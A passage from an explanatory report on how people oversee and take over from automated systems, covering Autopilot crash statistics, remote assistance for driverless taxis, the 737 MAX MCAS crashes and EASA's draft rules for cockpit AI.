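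The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, lent a Tesla with Autopilot to 14 people for a month each and filmed them. The drivers soon learned to respond to the first reminder, usually by nudging the wheel, so stronger warnings became rarer. But they did not become correspondingly more attentive. In 2024 the institute also rated the safeguards of 14 Level 2 systems, 11 as poor, two as marginal and one as acceptable. The ratings depend on factors such as whether the system checks both gaze and hands and how quickly it escalates its warnings. Like the regulation, they assess design, and it remains to be shown whether better-rated cars crash less.

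### Do assisted cars crash less?

Manufacturers reply that investigators look only at the failures. For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot, one for every 1.29 million miles driven in Teslas without it, and roughly one for every 700,000 miles across all cars in the United States. If those figures were comparable, Autopilot would be preventing far more crashes than inattentive drivers cause while using it, and stricter monitoring could lead to more deaths if it made people stop using Autopilot.

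The argument is sound in principle, but the figures are not comparable. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learns of a crash only when it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and that airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes American police record. Counting only that 18% would change the national figure from one crash in 700,000 miles to one in about 3.9 million, and reduce Autopilot's advantage over the average car from tenfold to less than twofold. Tesla also misses some severe crashes because the car has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna.

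Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes that problem, since the same equipment records the data for both figures, but it doesn't account for where people drive. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets whoever is driving. They also tend to take over when conditions become difficult. A crash that follows should count against Autopilot if the situation was already going wrong when the driver took over. Tesla counts crashes up to five seconds after Autopilot switches off, which captures some of these cases.

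The insurers' researchers used insurance claims and police reports, rather than the manufacturers' data, to compare BMW and Nissan cars with different levels of assistance. They found no convincing evidence that adding automatic steering to cruise control and emergency braking prevented crashes. But they could not tell whether the systems were on when a crash happened, so they could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

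To test automatic steering fairly, researchers would give two large groups of owners the same model of car, with the same emergency braking, and make automatic steering available to one group chosen at random. They would count every crash on comparable roads, whether or not the system was on, using police and insurance records as well as the cars' own data. The comparison would then include drivers who switched the system off just before a crash and drivers who had become less attentive in general.

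The test would have to be large, but it is possible. Suppose drivers without the system have one airbag crash per 4 million motorway miles, and the system would cut this by 20%. Each group would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take about 284,000 cars per group for one year, if each drove 5,000 motorway miles. If the owners used the system for only half of those miles, the reduction across the whole group would be 10%, and the test would need about four times as many miles. A fleet the size of the one Tesla recalled could drive enough miles for both groups in roughly fourteen months.

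## Driverless taxis that ask a remote person for help

A Level 4 taxi has no driver, so nobody on board can take over when its software cannot handle a situation. The car has to reach a safe state by itself, usually by stopping. An employee in an operations centre, perhaps on another continent, then helps it get moving again.

Uber's operator in Tempe had to watch one car the whole time. Most remote staff watch no particular car and act only when one sends a request. This spares them the long, dull monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain, but the car has to detect that it needs help.

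### Advice and remote control

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance while watching video from the car. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice, but the car's software still drives.

The difference between driving a car remotely and advising it matters most for delay. A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and each command reaches the car a moment after the driver gives it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for the company's American staff and 250 for its staff abroad. If somebody drove a car over the slower link, the two delays would add up to half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Another half second matters little when an adviser takes several seconds to answer a question from a stationary car.

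In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which kind of help they use. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) rules out remote driving for Aurora's driverless lorries. Tesla's reply allows it only as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo's reply describes a tool that specially trained staff could use to move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but they had never used it outside training.

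### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software cannot determine which lane the cones close, so it sends a question to the operations centre. Waymo's system assigns it to an available agent certified for that type of request.

The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video, which helps when joining in the middle of an event. In this case the agent only has to indicate the closed lane. In harder cases the agent can draw a path for the car to follow or ask it to use a certain lane. On one narrow, blocked street, an agent guided a car into a private driveway, which it would normally avoid, to let a lorry pass.

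The software checks the advice against what the sensors detect. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car keeps control while it waits for an answer and may solve the problem by itself. Waymo told Markey that this happens with the vast majority of requests, and that answers otherwise take "a matter of seconds" on average.

If the connection fails, Waymo's cars are designed to find a place to pull over. Aurora has made it a safety requirement that a lorry remain safe even if nobody answers its request for help. If remote advice cannot get a Waymo car moving, the company sends someone to collect it.

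A stopped car may be safe for its passengers but a problem for other people. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### A car that should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped, then moved towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

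Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. The car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It then failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position (Carrier Management, 2024). It classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

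Pulling over is a reasonable minimum risk manoeuvre after a scrape with another vehicle because it clears the lane, but any movement can be fatal if a person is under the car. Cruise's software therefore had to identify what the car had hit before it could choose a safe response, and it had to do so just after a collision, when its information was least reliable. A more cautious rule would keep the car still after any collision until a person had confirmed that nobody was underneath or beside it. On a motorway, the stationary car could cause another crash, but on a city street the rule would mostly cause delays.

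In a later collision in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked, hit a student and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency number before directing the car to the kerb. The student had minor injuries. Yet Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed it. An alert reaches the staff in about a tenth of a second, but they need longer to look under a car, so the alert cannot prevent another dragging if the car does not wait for them.

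According to the timeline by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, the car sent Cruise's remote staff a 14-second video about three minutes after the crash. The video showed the collision but not the dragging, so anyone who relied on it would have thought that the car had stopped and not moved again.

Regulators also got an incomplete account. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. In meetings on 3 October, Cruise played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and Cruise's staff did not mention it aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly why California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits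 on 24 October. Cruise did describe the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, according to the legal scholar Smith (2024).

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. However, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence the agency's investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. NHTSA separately fined the company $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024).

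One technical remedy is for engineers to require the car to record and send everything from before the first impact until its final stop. Remote staff would then know if the car moved again after the impact, and the company could not easily overlook that movement when reporting the crash.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

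The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and instructed its cars to park.

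This is the company's explanation, but Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a similar one. He told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

### Why a plan based on averages breaks down

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose a company runs 100 cars, and each needs one minute of help per hour. That makes 100 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep 1.7 people busy (100 ÷ 60). If each car needs ten one-minute answers per hour, the work rises to 1,000 minutes, enough for 16.7 people.

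Even on an ordinary day the company needs more than two people, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. Suppose that cars send requests at random, independently of one another, and that the time to answer varies around an average of one minute. Standard queueing formulas then give these results for 100 requests an hour:

| People on duty | Share of requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
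|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 2 minutes 16 seconds |
| 3 | 30% | 13 seconds |
| 4 | 10% | 3 seconds |

Four people seem like plenty in normal conditions, but they are too few during a power failure. Every car then needs a minute of help after each five minutes of driving, which would be ten requests an hour if no car had to wait. Four people can answer only four requests a minute, so each of the 100 cars gets help once every 25 minutes. It spends 5 of those minutes driving, 1 getting help and 19 waiting. At any moment, about 76 cars are stopped in the street waiting for an answer.

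The plan failed because it treated the requests as independent. If they were, an hour with more than 130 requests would occur less than once in 500 hours, and an hour with 1,000 practically never. But when the traffic lights went dark, all the cars had the same reason to send a request at the same time. An average over ordinary days tells planners almost nothing about such an hour, just as the separate miss rates of a person and an AI cannot show how often both miss the same hazard.

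Stalled cars can also create more work by trapping others. Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut. Staff may have to free the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if each staff member sees only one car and one question.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. If each answer took a minute, they could give 4,200 answers an hour, or 1.4 per car. At 20 seconds each, they could give 4.2 per car each hour. Waymo does not publish how many requests its cars send, so outsiders cannot tell how much spare capacity the agents have.

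Keeping 17 people on duty for an event that happens once a year would be expensive, so companies try to reduce the number of requests instead. Zoox told Markey in its reply that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available when necessary. Waymo is giving its whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars can cross dark junctions with fewer checks.

A safety requirement could combine these measures. For example, it might require the company to stop sending cars on new trips whenever the average wait passes 30 seconds, and to park empty cars before they need help. Engineers could test this by replaying a day's requests at ten times the normal rate to the staff who would be on duty. They would also have to check the cars' decisions at dark junctions more thoroughly, because fewer people would be confirming them.

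### When the remote answer is wrong

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

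This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent replied. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear whether the agent misread the picture, saw too little of it or was influenced by the other traffic.

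The companies had all assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more believable when the car can check the advice against its own sensors. If an agent draws a path through a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. In Austin, the software had asked because it was unsure about a fact, so it had no firm basis for rejecting the answer. The agent was the only safeguard, even though the car was officially in control throughout.

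It would be safer to require more agreement for a no than for a yes, because a wrong yes would delay the car for perhaps a minute, whereas a wrong no could kill a child. Waymo could let one agent keep the car waiting but require two to send it past a possible school bus. The second agent should not see the first one's answer, since people who know what a colleague has decided tend to look for evidence that the colleague was right. Both agents would still depend on the same cameras, so the second check would not catch every error.

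Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update after incidents with school buses, but the Austin school district reported more incidents on 12 and 14 January.

### Five people and a small ferry

Remote staff have to understand a situation that began before they were involved, and a Norwegian experiment gives some idea of what they need. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) had five people take over a five-metre experimental ferry from a control room. Three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely.

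The researchers told each participant to imagine being the captain of ten self-driving ferries. One ferry then came to a buoy with a diver's flag, which means that people may be under the water. The researchers triggered the alert by hand. An AI model that interprets images chose a cautious path from a set that the system had already checked for open water, and the ferry began to follow it. The participant came to the controls only after this, found out what was wrong and steered to the nearest dock with a joystick, which overrode the automatic system.

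The model took about 30 seconds to choose. At its normal speed of 2 knots, the ferry covers about 31 metres in that time. A car can usually stop and wait, but a boat drifts unless it uses its engines to stay in place, and staying in place may be wrong if a nearby vessel is on fire. In a separate test on 40 harbour scenes, most human raters accepted the best model's path in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always staying put.

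All five participants took over safely and docked, but several didn't know whether the ferry was steering itself or only suggesting a course. This is mode confusion at the worst moment, because the person has to know whose commands the vessel is following. The participants wanted:

- a permanent, obvious sign of who was in control
- the hazard, the ferry's path and a safe route drawn on the camera picture, so that they did not have to look back and forth between video and map
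- a few words of explanation in place of a paragraph
- the time when the system first detected the hazard and when it last saw it

The researchers had planned for the last of these by showing the time since detection on the map. Participants overlooked it while watching the video, so putting information on the screen does not ensure that a person in a hurry will notice it.

A test with five people from inside the organisation, in one scenario, is too small to establish how often such takeovers succeed, and each person had only one real ferry to deal with. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment by Veitch and colleagues (2024) in which operators did worse with three vessels than with one, and in which takeovers went differently when operators had 20 seconds to respond instead of 60. They know of no published work showing that one person can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic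 conditions.

### What regulators require

Few rules cover remote staff, so companies largely set their own. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. Zoox trains its staff under a California regulation, and the federal exemption that covers its unusual vehicles adds training and reporting duties.

| Matter | Official requirement | What companies reported in early 2026 |
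|---|---|---|
| Delay | No federal limit | Average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds; Aurora and Tesla gave no figure |
| Training | No federal standard; Californian rules apply to Zoox | Waymo certifies agents for each type of request and recertifies them every six months |
| Staffing | No federal minimum or limit on shifts | Aurora uses 12-hour shifts; Tesla's staff typically do 7.5 hours of active work |
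| Reporting | Companies must report crashes to NHTSA | None of the seven disclosed how often its remote staff intervene |

In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo followed a voluntary industry guide from 2023. The agent in Austin gave the wrong answer in January 2026. An audit of training and procedures can show that staff are prepared, but measuring how often they are wrong requires checking a large sample of their answers against what was on the road.

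Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March a planned bill on where remote staff work, how long the delay may be, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report. Markey is particularly critical of Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The agent who wrongly answered the question about a school bus was in Michigan, though knowledge of local road rules matters for such questions. The connection to the Philippines adds a tenth of a second, which is small compared with the time a car can spend in a queue. The reporting rules could do more for safety if they covered the number of requests, the longest waits and the rate of wrong answers. Crash reports alone would miss a case like the one in Austin, which was discovered because the school district's buses carry cameras.

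The United Nations' first rules on automated driving do not cover remote assistance, and the group that wrote them has listed the topic for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In May 2026 the group was seeking three more years for its remaining tasks. A British proposal for the guidance accompanying the rules would let manufacturers comply with police instructions by intervening remotely or by letting an officer drive the car, as happened in Austin.

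## Aircraft: assumed pilot responses and requirements for cockpit AI

Airline pilots are better prepared to take over from a machine than most of the operators discussed so far. They fly in pairs, practise failures in simulators and have written procedures for most emergencies. An aircraft manufacturer can therefore rely on them, within limits, when it asks a regulator to approve a design. With the 737 MAX, Boeing relied on pilots to do more than they could, and 346 people died in two crashes.

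The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed both aircraft towards the ground, was conventional software that followed fixed rules and contained no AI. But investigators have documented unusually well what Boeing assumed pilots would do if MCAS malfunctioned, and anyone who designs AI for a cockpit has to make the same kind of assumption.

### How one sensor set off MCAS

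The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added MCAS to counter this, according to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS worked only while the pilots flew by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

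The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough for MCAS to move the stabiliser. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they had used the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. A faulty sensor can read high for the whole flight, so pilots who used only the trim switches might have to keep correcting the movement.

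To end the cycle, the pilots had to set two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. This also disables their own trim switches, so they then have to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. Crews are better off trimming the aircraft level first, because if they cut the power while the nose is still trimmed down, they have to keep pulling on the control column.

### Three crews with the same fault

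The first crew to face the fault, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, landed safely. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. After several automatic movements, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. He turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on to their destination, trimming by hand.

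On 29 October, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The left stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings may be about to lose lift, activated during takeoff. The left instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the right ones, so the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's speed and altitude. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up.

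A little later the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. In the next six minutes MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but only partly towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had no reason to connect the stabiliser's movements with the flaps.

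Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. It described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Its left angle-of-attack sensor soon read 74.5 degrees, 59.2 more than the right, and MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain countered part of this movement, and all of the next one MCAS made. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently set them, as the directive required. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control columns. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs from the pilots, which suggests that the trim motor had power again. Five seconds later MCAS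 pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

This crew identified the right procedure and carried out its main step. They still had no easy way to recover, because stopping the machine also removed the quickest means of undoing what it had done. Designers of an override have to consider what state it leaves the operator in, as well as whether it works.

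### Four seconds

Boeing had considered that MCAS might move the stabiliser when it shouldn't. Its engineers assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. They also assumed that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The NTSB notes that Boeing used these assumptions for all its models and that they were consistent with FAA guidance.

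According to the September 2020 final report of the US House of Representatives' transport committee, the guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but a test pilot in a Boeing simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement and judged the result catastrophic. This was one pilot, and Boeing later changed MCAS considerably, so the session doesn't show how long pilots usually take. But a test pilot is likely to be more alert to such a failure than an airline pilot on a routine flight, so even one slow response was reason enough to test many more people.

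The difference matters because the stabiliser keeps moving while the pilot works out what is happening. A ten-second movement at a steady rate is 40% complete after four seconds. The Ethiopian captain first used the trim switches about three seconds after the nine-second movement ended, or roughly 12 seconds after it began. This undid part of the movement, though he may well have responded sooner by pulling on the column.

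### What the simulator left out

The test pilots who evaluated the hazard for Boeing had an easier job than the crews because the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor. The engineers made the simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots felt the column grow heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to the movement regardless of its cause.

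In the real aircraft, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings differed. The Ethiopian crew had a general caution alert as well. Each of these alerts suggests a different problem, and some have their own checklist. A pilot who believes the stick shaker will want to lower the nose, which MCAS was already doing. The sensor therefore both started the hazard and made the pilots less able to stop it.

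The probability of an accident was therefore:

P(crash) = P(sensor fault) × P(crew fails to recover, given all the effects of the sensor fault)

Boeing estimated the second factor in a cockpit with only one of those effects. Multiplying the two factors wrongly assumes that the sensor fault had no other effect on the crew. It is the same mistake as multiplying the separate miss rates of a person and an AI that err on the same cases.

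French investigators had described a similar problem in an earlier accident, the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus A330 into the Atlantic. After the aircraft's speed probes became blocked, a succession of messages did not help the crew identify the cause or the right procedure. The NTSB also cites research in which competing alerts narrowed people's attention and delayed their response.

### How the assumption set the rating

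Engineers rate how severe a hazard would be, and the rating determines how rare they must make it. Boeing rated this one "major", which means it could reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or increase their workload. The two worse ratings were "hazardous" and "catastrophic". In 2016, after redesigning MCAS to work at lower speeds as well, Boeing checked the rating again in a moving simulator and left it unchanged.

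Aircraft engineers commonly allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic failure up to once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Suppose an airline has 400 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day, or about 1.17 million hours a year in total. A failure rated major could then happen almost 12 times a year. This is tolerable if every crew recovers. If one crew in ten does not, the airline could lose more than one aircraft a year while the failure rate stays within the limit.

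A catastrophic rating would have allowed the same fleet one failure in about 860 years and ruled out a design that depended on one sensor. The expected response of the pilots lowered the severity rating, which made the single sensor acceptable.

The FAA's guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure, but one condition is that they design the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. Boeing couldn't show that it had met this condition for the MCAS failure without examining all the warnings that would accompany the failure. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once.

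### Seven recommendations and the repaired aircraft

The NTSB made seven recommendations, all to the FAA, and three of them concern existing designs. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess every MAX hazard for which it had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts they might face, and then change the design, procedures or training where needed. It also recommended that the FAA require the same of the makers of other large passenger aircraft, and notify foreign regulators, who often work to similar standards.

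In two more recommendations, the safety board asked the FAA to develop tools for testing assumptions about pilots, and then to write them into its rules. According to a 2002 study by the FAA and industry, nobody had a way to estimate how likely human error was in a given design. The board thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but manufacturers did not have to use them. In the last two recommendations, the board asked for standards, and then a requirement, for systems that tell pilots which of several alerts to deal with first.

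Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with new software that compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator. These changes greatly reduce the demands on the crew, which makes them a stronger remedy than the 2018 directive, which gave crews instructions but left the aircraft unchanged.

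In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law that called for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. Two years later Congress required Boeing to give the MAX an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick-shaker warning.

### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to settle such questions for AI before it becomes common in cockpits. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) divides AI systems into four levels, from those that analyse information in the background to those that operate with little or no human involvement. In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan (2025) of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, describes the finer grades within Levels 1 to 3.

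| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Does not deal with it directly |
| 1A and 1B | Supports the person with information, analysis or advice | Decides and acts |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work and reports what it does | Sets the goal and oversees the AI |
| 2B, collaboration | Works towards a shared goal, takes the initiative and can negotiate over who does what | Works with the AI and oversees it |
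| 3A | Runs the operation | Supervises and can step in |
| 3B | Runs the operation | Cannot step in |

The largest change for pilots comes between 2A and 2B. At 2A, the AI helps the pilot reach the pilot's own goal, and the two don't need to share an understanding of the situation. They need that shared understanding at 2B because either may change the plan during the flight. Kirwan writes that no AI in civil aviation does this yet.

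MCAS was not AI, but it resembled Level 2A in that it acted automatically under the pilots' oversight. Level 2A also requires the system to tell the person what it is doing, however, and MCAS had no display of its own. The crew could see the trim wheel turn and feel the column, and had to infer the rest while the stick shaker was going off.

Human factors is one of the themes in EASA's framework for trustworthy AI. EASA calls for "a clear and workable human role" that covers training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and warns that simply putting a person in the loop is not enough. At Level 2, its guidance also covers how the AI and the person reach a shared understanding of the situation, and how the AI should share its diagnosis when something goes wrong.

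EASA also lists questions for authorities to ask applicants seeking approval for an AI system. One is whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". To answer that properly, Boeing would have needed evidence about how crews respond to a faulty sensor and all the alerts it triggers. Another question is whether the tests cover abnormal and rare conditions as well as normal ones.

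### Rules still in draft

EASA has published guidance on AI for several years but is only now turning that guidance into rules. EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI systems that learn from data and offers guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal applies to AI that assists people or works with them, roughly Levels 1 and 2.

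The comment period closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is to adapt the general requirements to each part of aviation, so a manufacturer of cockpit equipment does not yet know exactly what it will have to prove.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which extends its guidance to Level 3. Comments are due by 12 August. The draft adds "advanced automation", in which the person may be somewhere else or not present at all during the operation, according to the announcement (EASA, 2026). A remote person would face some of the same problems as the remote staff of a taxi company, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for an answer.

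Most of the products on offer are less ambitious. At its AI conference in September, EASA showed ten systems chosen from 50 entries. One of them, FOR-DEC AI by the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, organises information for the crew, compares their options and points out what is uncertain. Ryan quotes the company's assurance that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Boeing could have given the same assurance about the pilots of the MAX, who had the authority to stop MCAS at any moment but lacked a clear indication of what to stop.

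### From principles to 165 questions

Aviation has learned much of what it knows about people and automation from accidents. After computer screens replaced dials in cockpits, automation contributed to a series of crashes. In the 1990s, Charles Billings of NASA drew principles from them, including that pilots must be able to monitor the automation and that it must not fail silently. Kirwan argues that AI is developing too fast for the industry to wait for another series of crashes to learn from, and therefore wants designers to have detailed requirements beforehand.

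Kirwan developed the resulting 165 requirements in HAIKU, an EU-funded research project. They cover eight areas, from the division of roles to training and staffing, and 51 of them overlap with EASA's guidance. Most are questions for a design team. For example, if the AI unexpectedly gives control back, does the person have enough information to take it safely? Has the person seen the AI give wrong advice in training? Are there enough displays that bypass the AI for the person to check the aircraft's true state?

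Kirwan also holds that only people can bear responsibility, so after an accident a court may ask pilots why they failed to recognise bad advice from an AI, or why they rejected good advice. Pilots may therefore hesitate to use an override even if it is easy to operate. Kirwan suggests working through hypothetical legal cases before real ones arise.

### A cockpit assistant for startled pilots

HAIKU tried the questions on several prototypes, including FOCUS, an assistant for a single-pilot aircraft. A sudden event such as a lightning strike can startle pilots so badly that they think less clearly for about 20 seconds. That is five times the four seconds assumed for the MAX, and here there is no second pilot to help.

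FOCUS measures the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and a machine-learning model uses these to detect startle. A camera tracks the pilot's eyes, and the software compares where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires attention. If the aircraft is sinking and the pilot is staring at something else, FOCUS highlights the vertical speed on the main display. Once the pilot has looked there, it highlights the next instrument, unless the pilot has already found it. It never operates the controls, and the pilot can switch it off at any time.

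The design team went through the requirements in a review that typically took a full day. For each one they recorded a yes, a no, "not applicable" or "to be decided", along with a reason. Kirwan gives some of the answers for FOCUS:

| Matter | What the designers had to answer | Answer for FOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Is the person still in charge? | Yes. The pilot flies, and the assistant only directs attention. |
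| Override | Does the AI's autonomy change during use, and who decides when? | To be decided. Startle triggers the assistant, but the pilot can turn it on or off. |
| Explanation | Can the pilot get some explanation of what the AI is doing? | Yes, on a tablet beside the pilot, though there was little time to read it. |
| Workload | Can the pilot stay ahead of events, except for short periods? | Yes. The pilot only reacts at first, but the period is short. |
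| Error recovery | Can the pilot detect the AI's errors and step in? | Yes. Pilots in the simulations noticed when something was wrong. |
| Trust | Does the pilot trust the AI without trusting it too much, and know how to recognise a malfunction? | Pilots did not over-trust it, but nobody had taught them to recognise malfunctions. |

The answer about explanation shows why a requirement has to fit the time available. A pilot recovering from a lightning strike cannot read a tablet, so in the first seconds the highlighted instrument has to be enough. An explanation on the tablet would be more useful afterwards, or in a slower emergency such as an electronic fault. The nurse with the insulin pump, by contrast, had time to read a screen before changing the dose.

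The answer on error recovery is weaker than it looks because it omits how many errors the pilots missed. The errors in HAIKU's simulations usually came from the assistants' databases, and Kirwan expects developers to remove most of these errors before the systems enter service. Pilots will then see fewer errors and may become less ready for the ones that remain, as Bainbridge warned.

The review raised 27 points for the FOCUS team to consider. The designers worked on how to show whether the assistant was on or off, which helps prevent mode confusion, and on how to measure the pilot's workload. They also considered whether the assistant's highlighting might interfere with other alerts during an emergency, a kind of interaction that Boeing had left out of its MCAS tests.

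A faulty sensor would be an especially useful test for FOCUS, because the assistant gets its data about the aircraft from the same system as the instruments. If a sensor is wrong, FOCUS might confidently direct the pilot to a false figure. Displays that bypass the AI would not help if they relied on the same sensor. The pilot needs at least one independent source, and the assistant has to make it easier to find.

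### What the simulator trials found

HAIKU tested FOCUS twice in a fixed A320 simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse. Five pilots took part in the first trial and 12 in the second. The emergency in both trials was a lightning strike. Kirwan reports that FOCUS helped startled pilots regain situation awareness and control quickly, but gives no times or error rates. Pilots in the first trial liked the colour coding but found red too strong. They also suggested a voice, so the designers added spoken prompts such as "vertical speed!" before the second trial.

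The second cockpit assistant, COMBI, helps a two-person crew when a storm closes both their destination and their planned alternative. Finding another airport normally takes them 12 to 15 minutes, because they must weigh the remaining fuel, runway length, weather and passengers' onward travel. COMBI suggests up to three airports in less than a minute. The crew can ask which factors it prioritized, change those priorities, or ignore it and search for themselves. Kirwan places it between Levels 2A and 2B because there is some negotiation.

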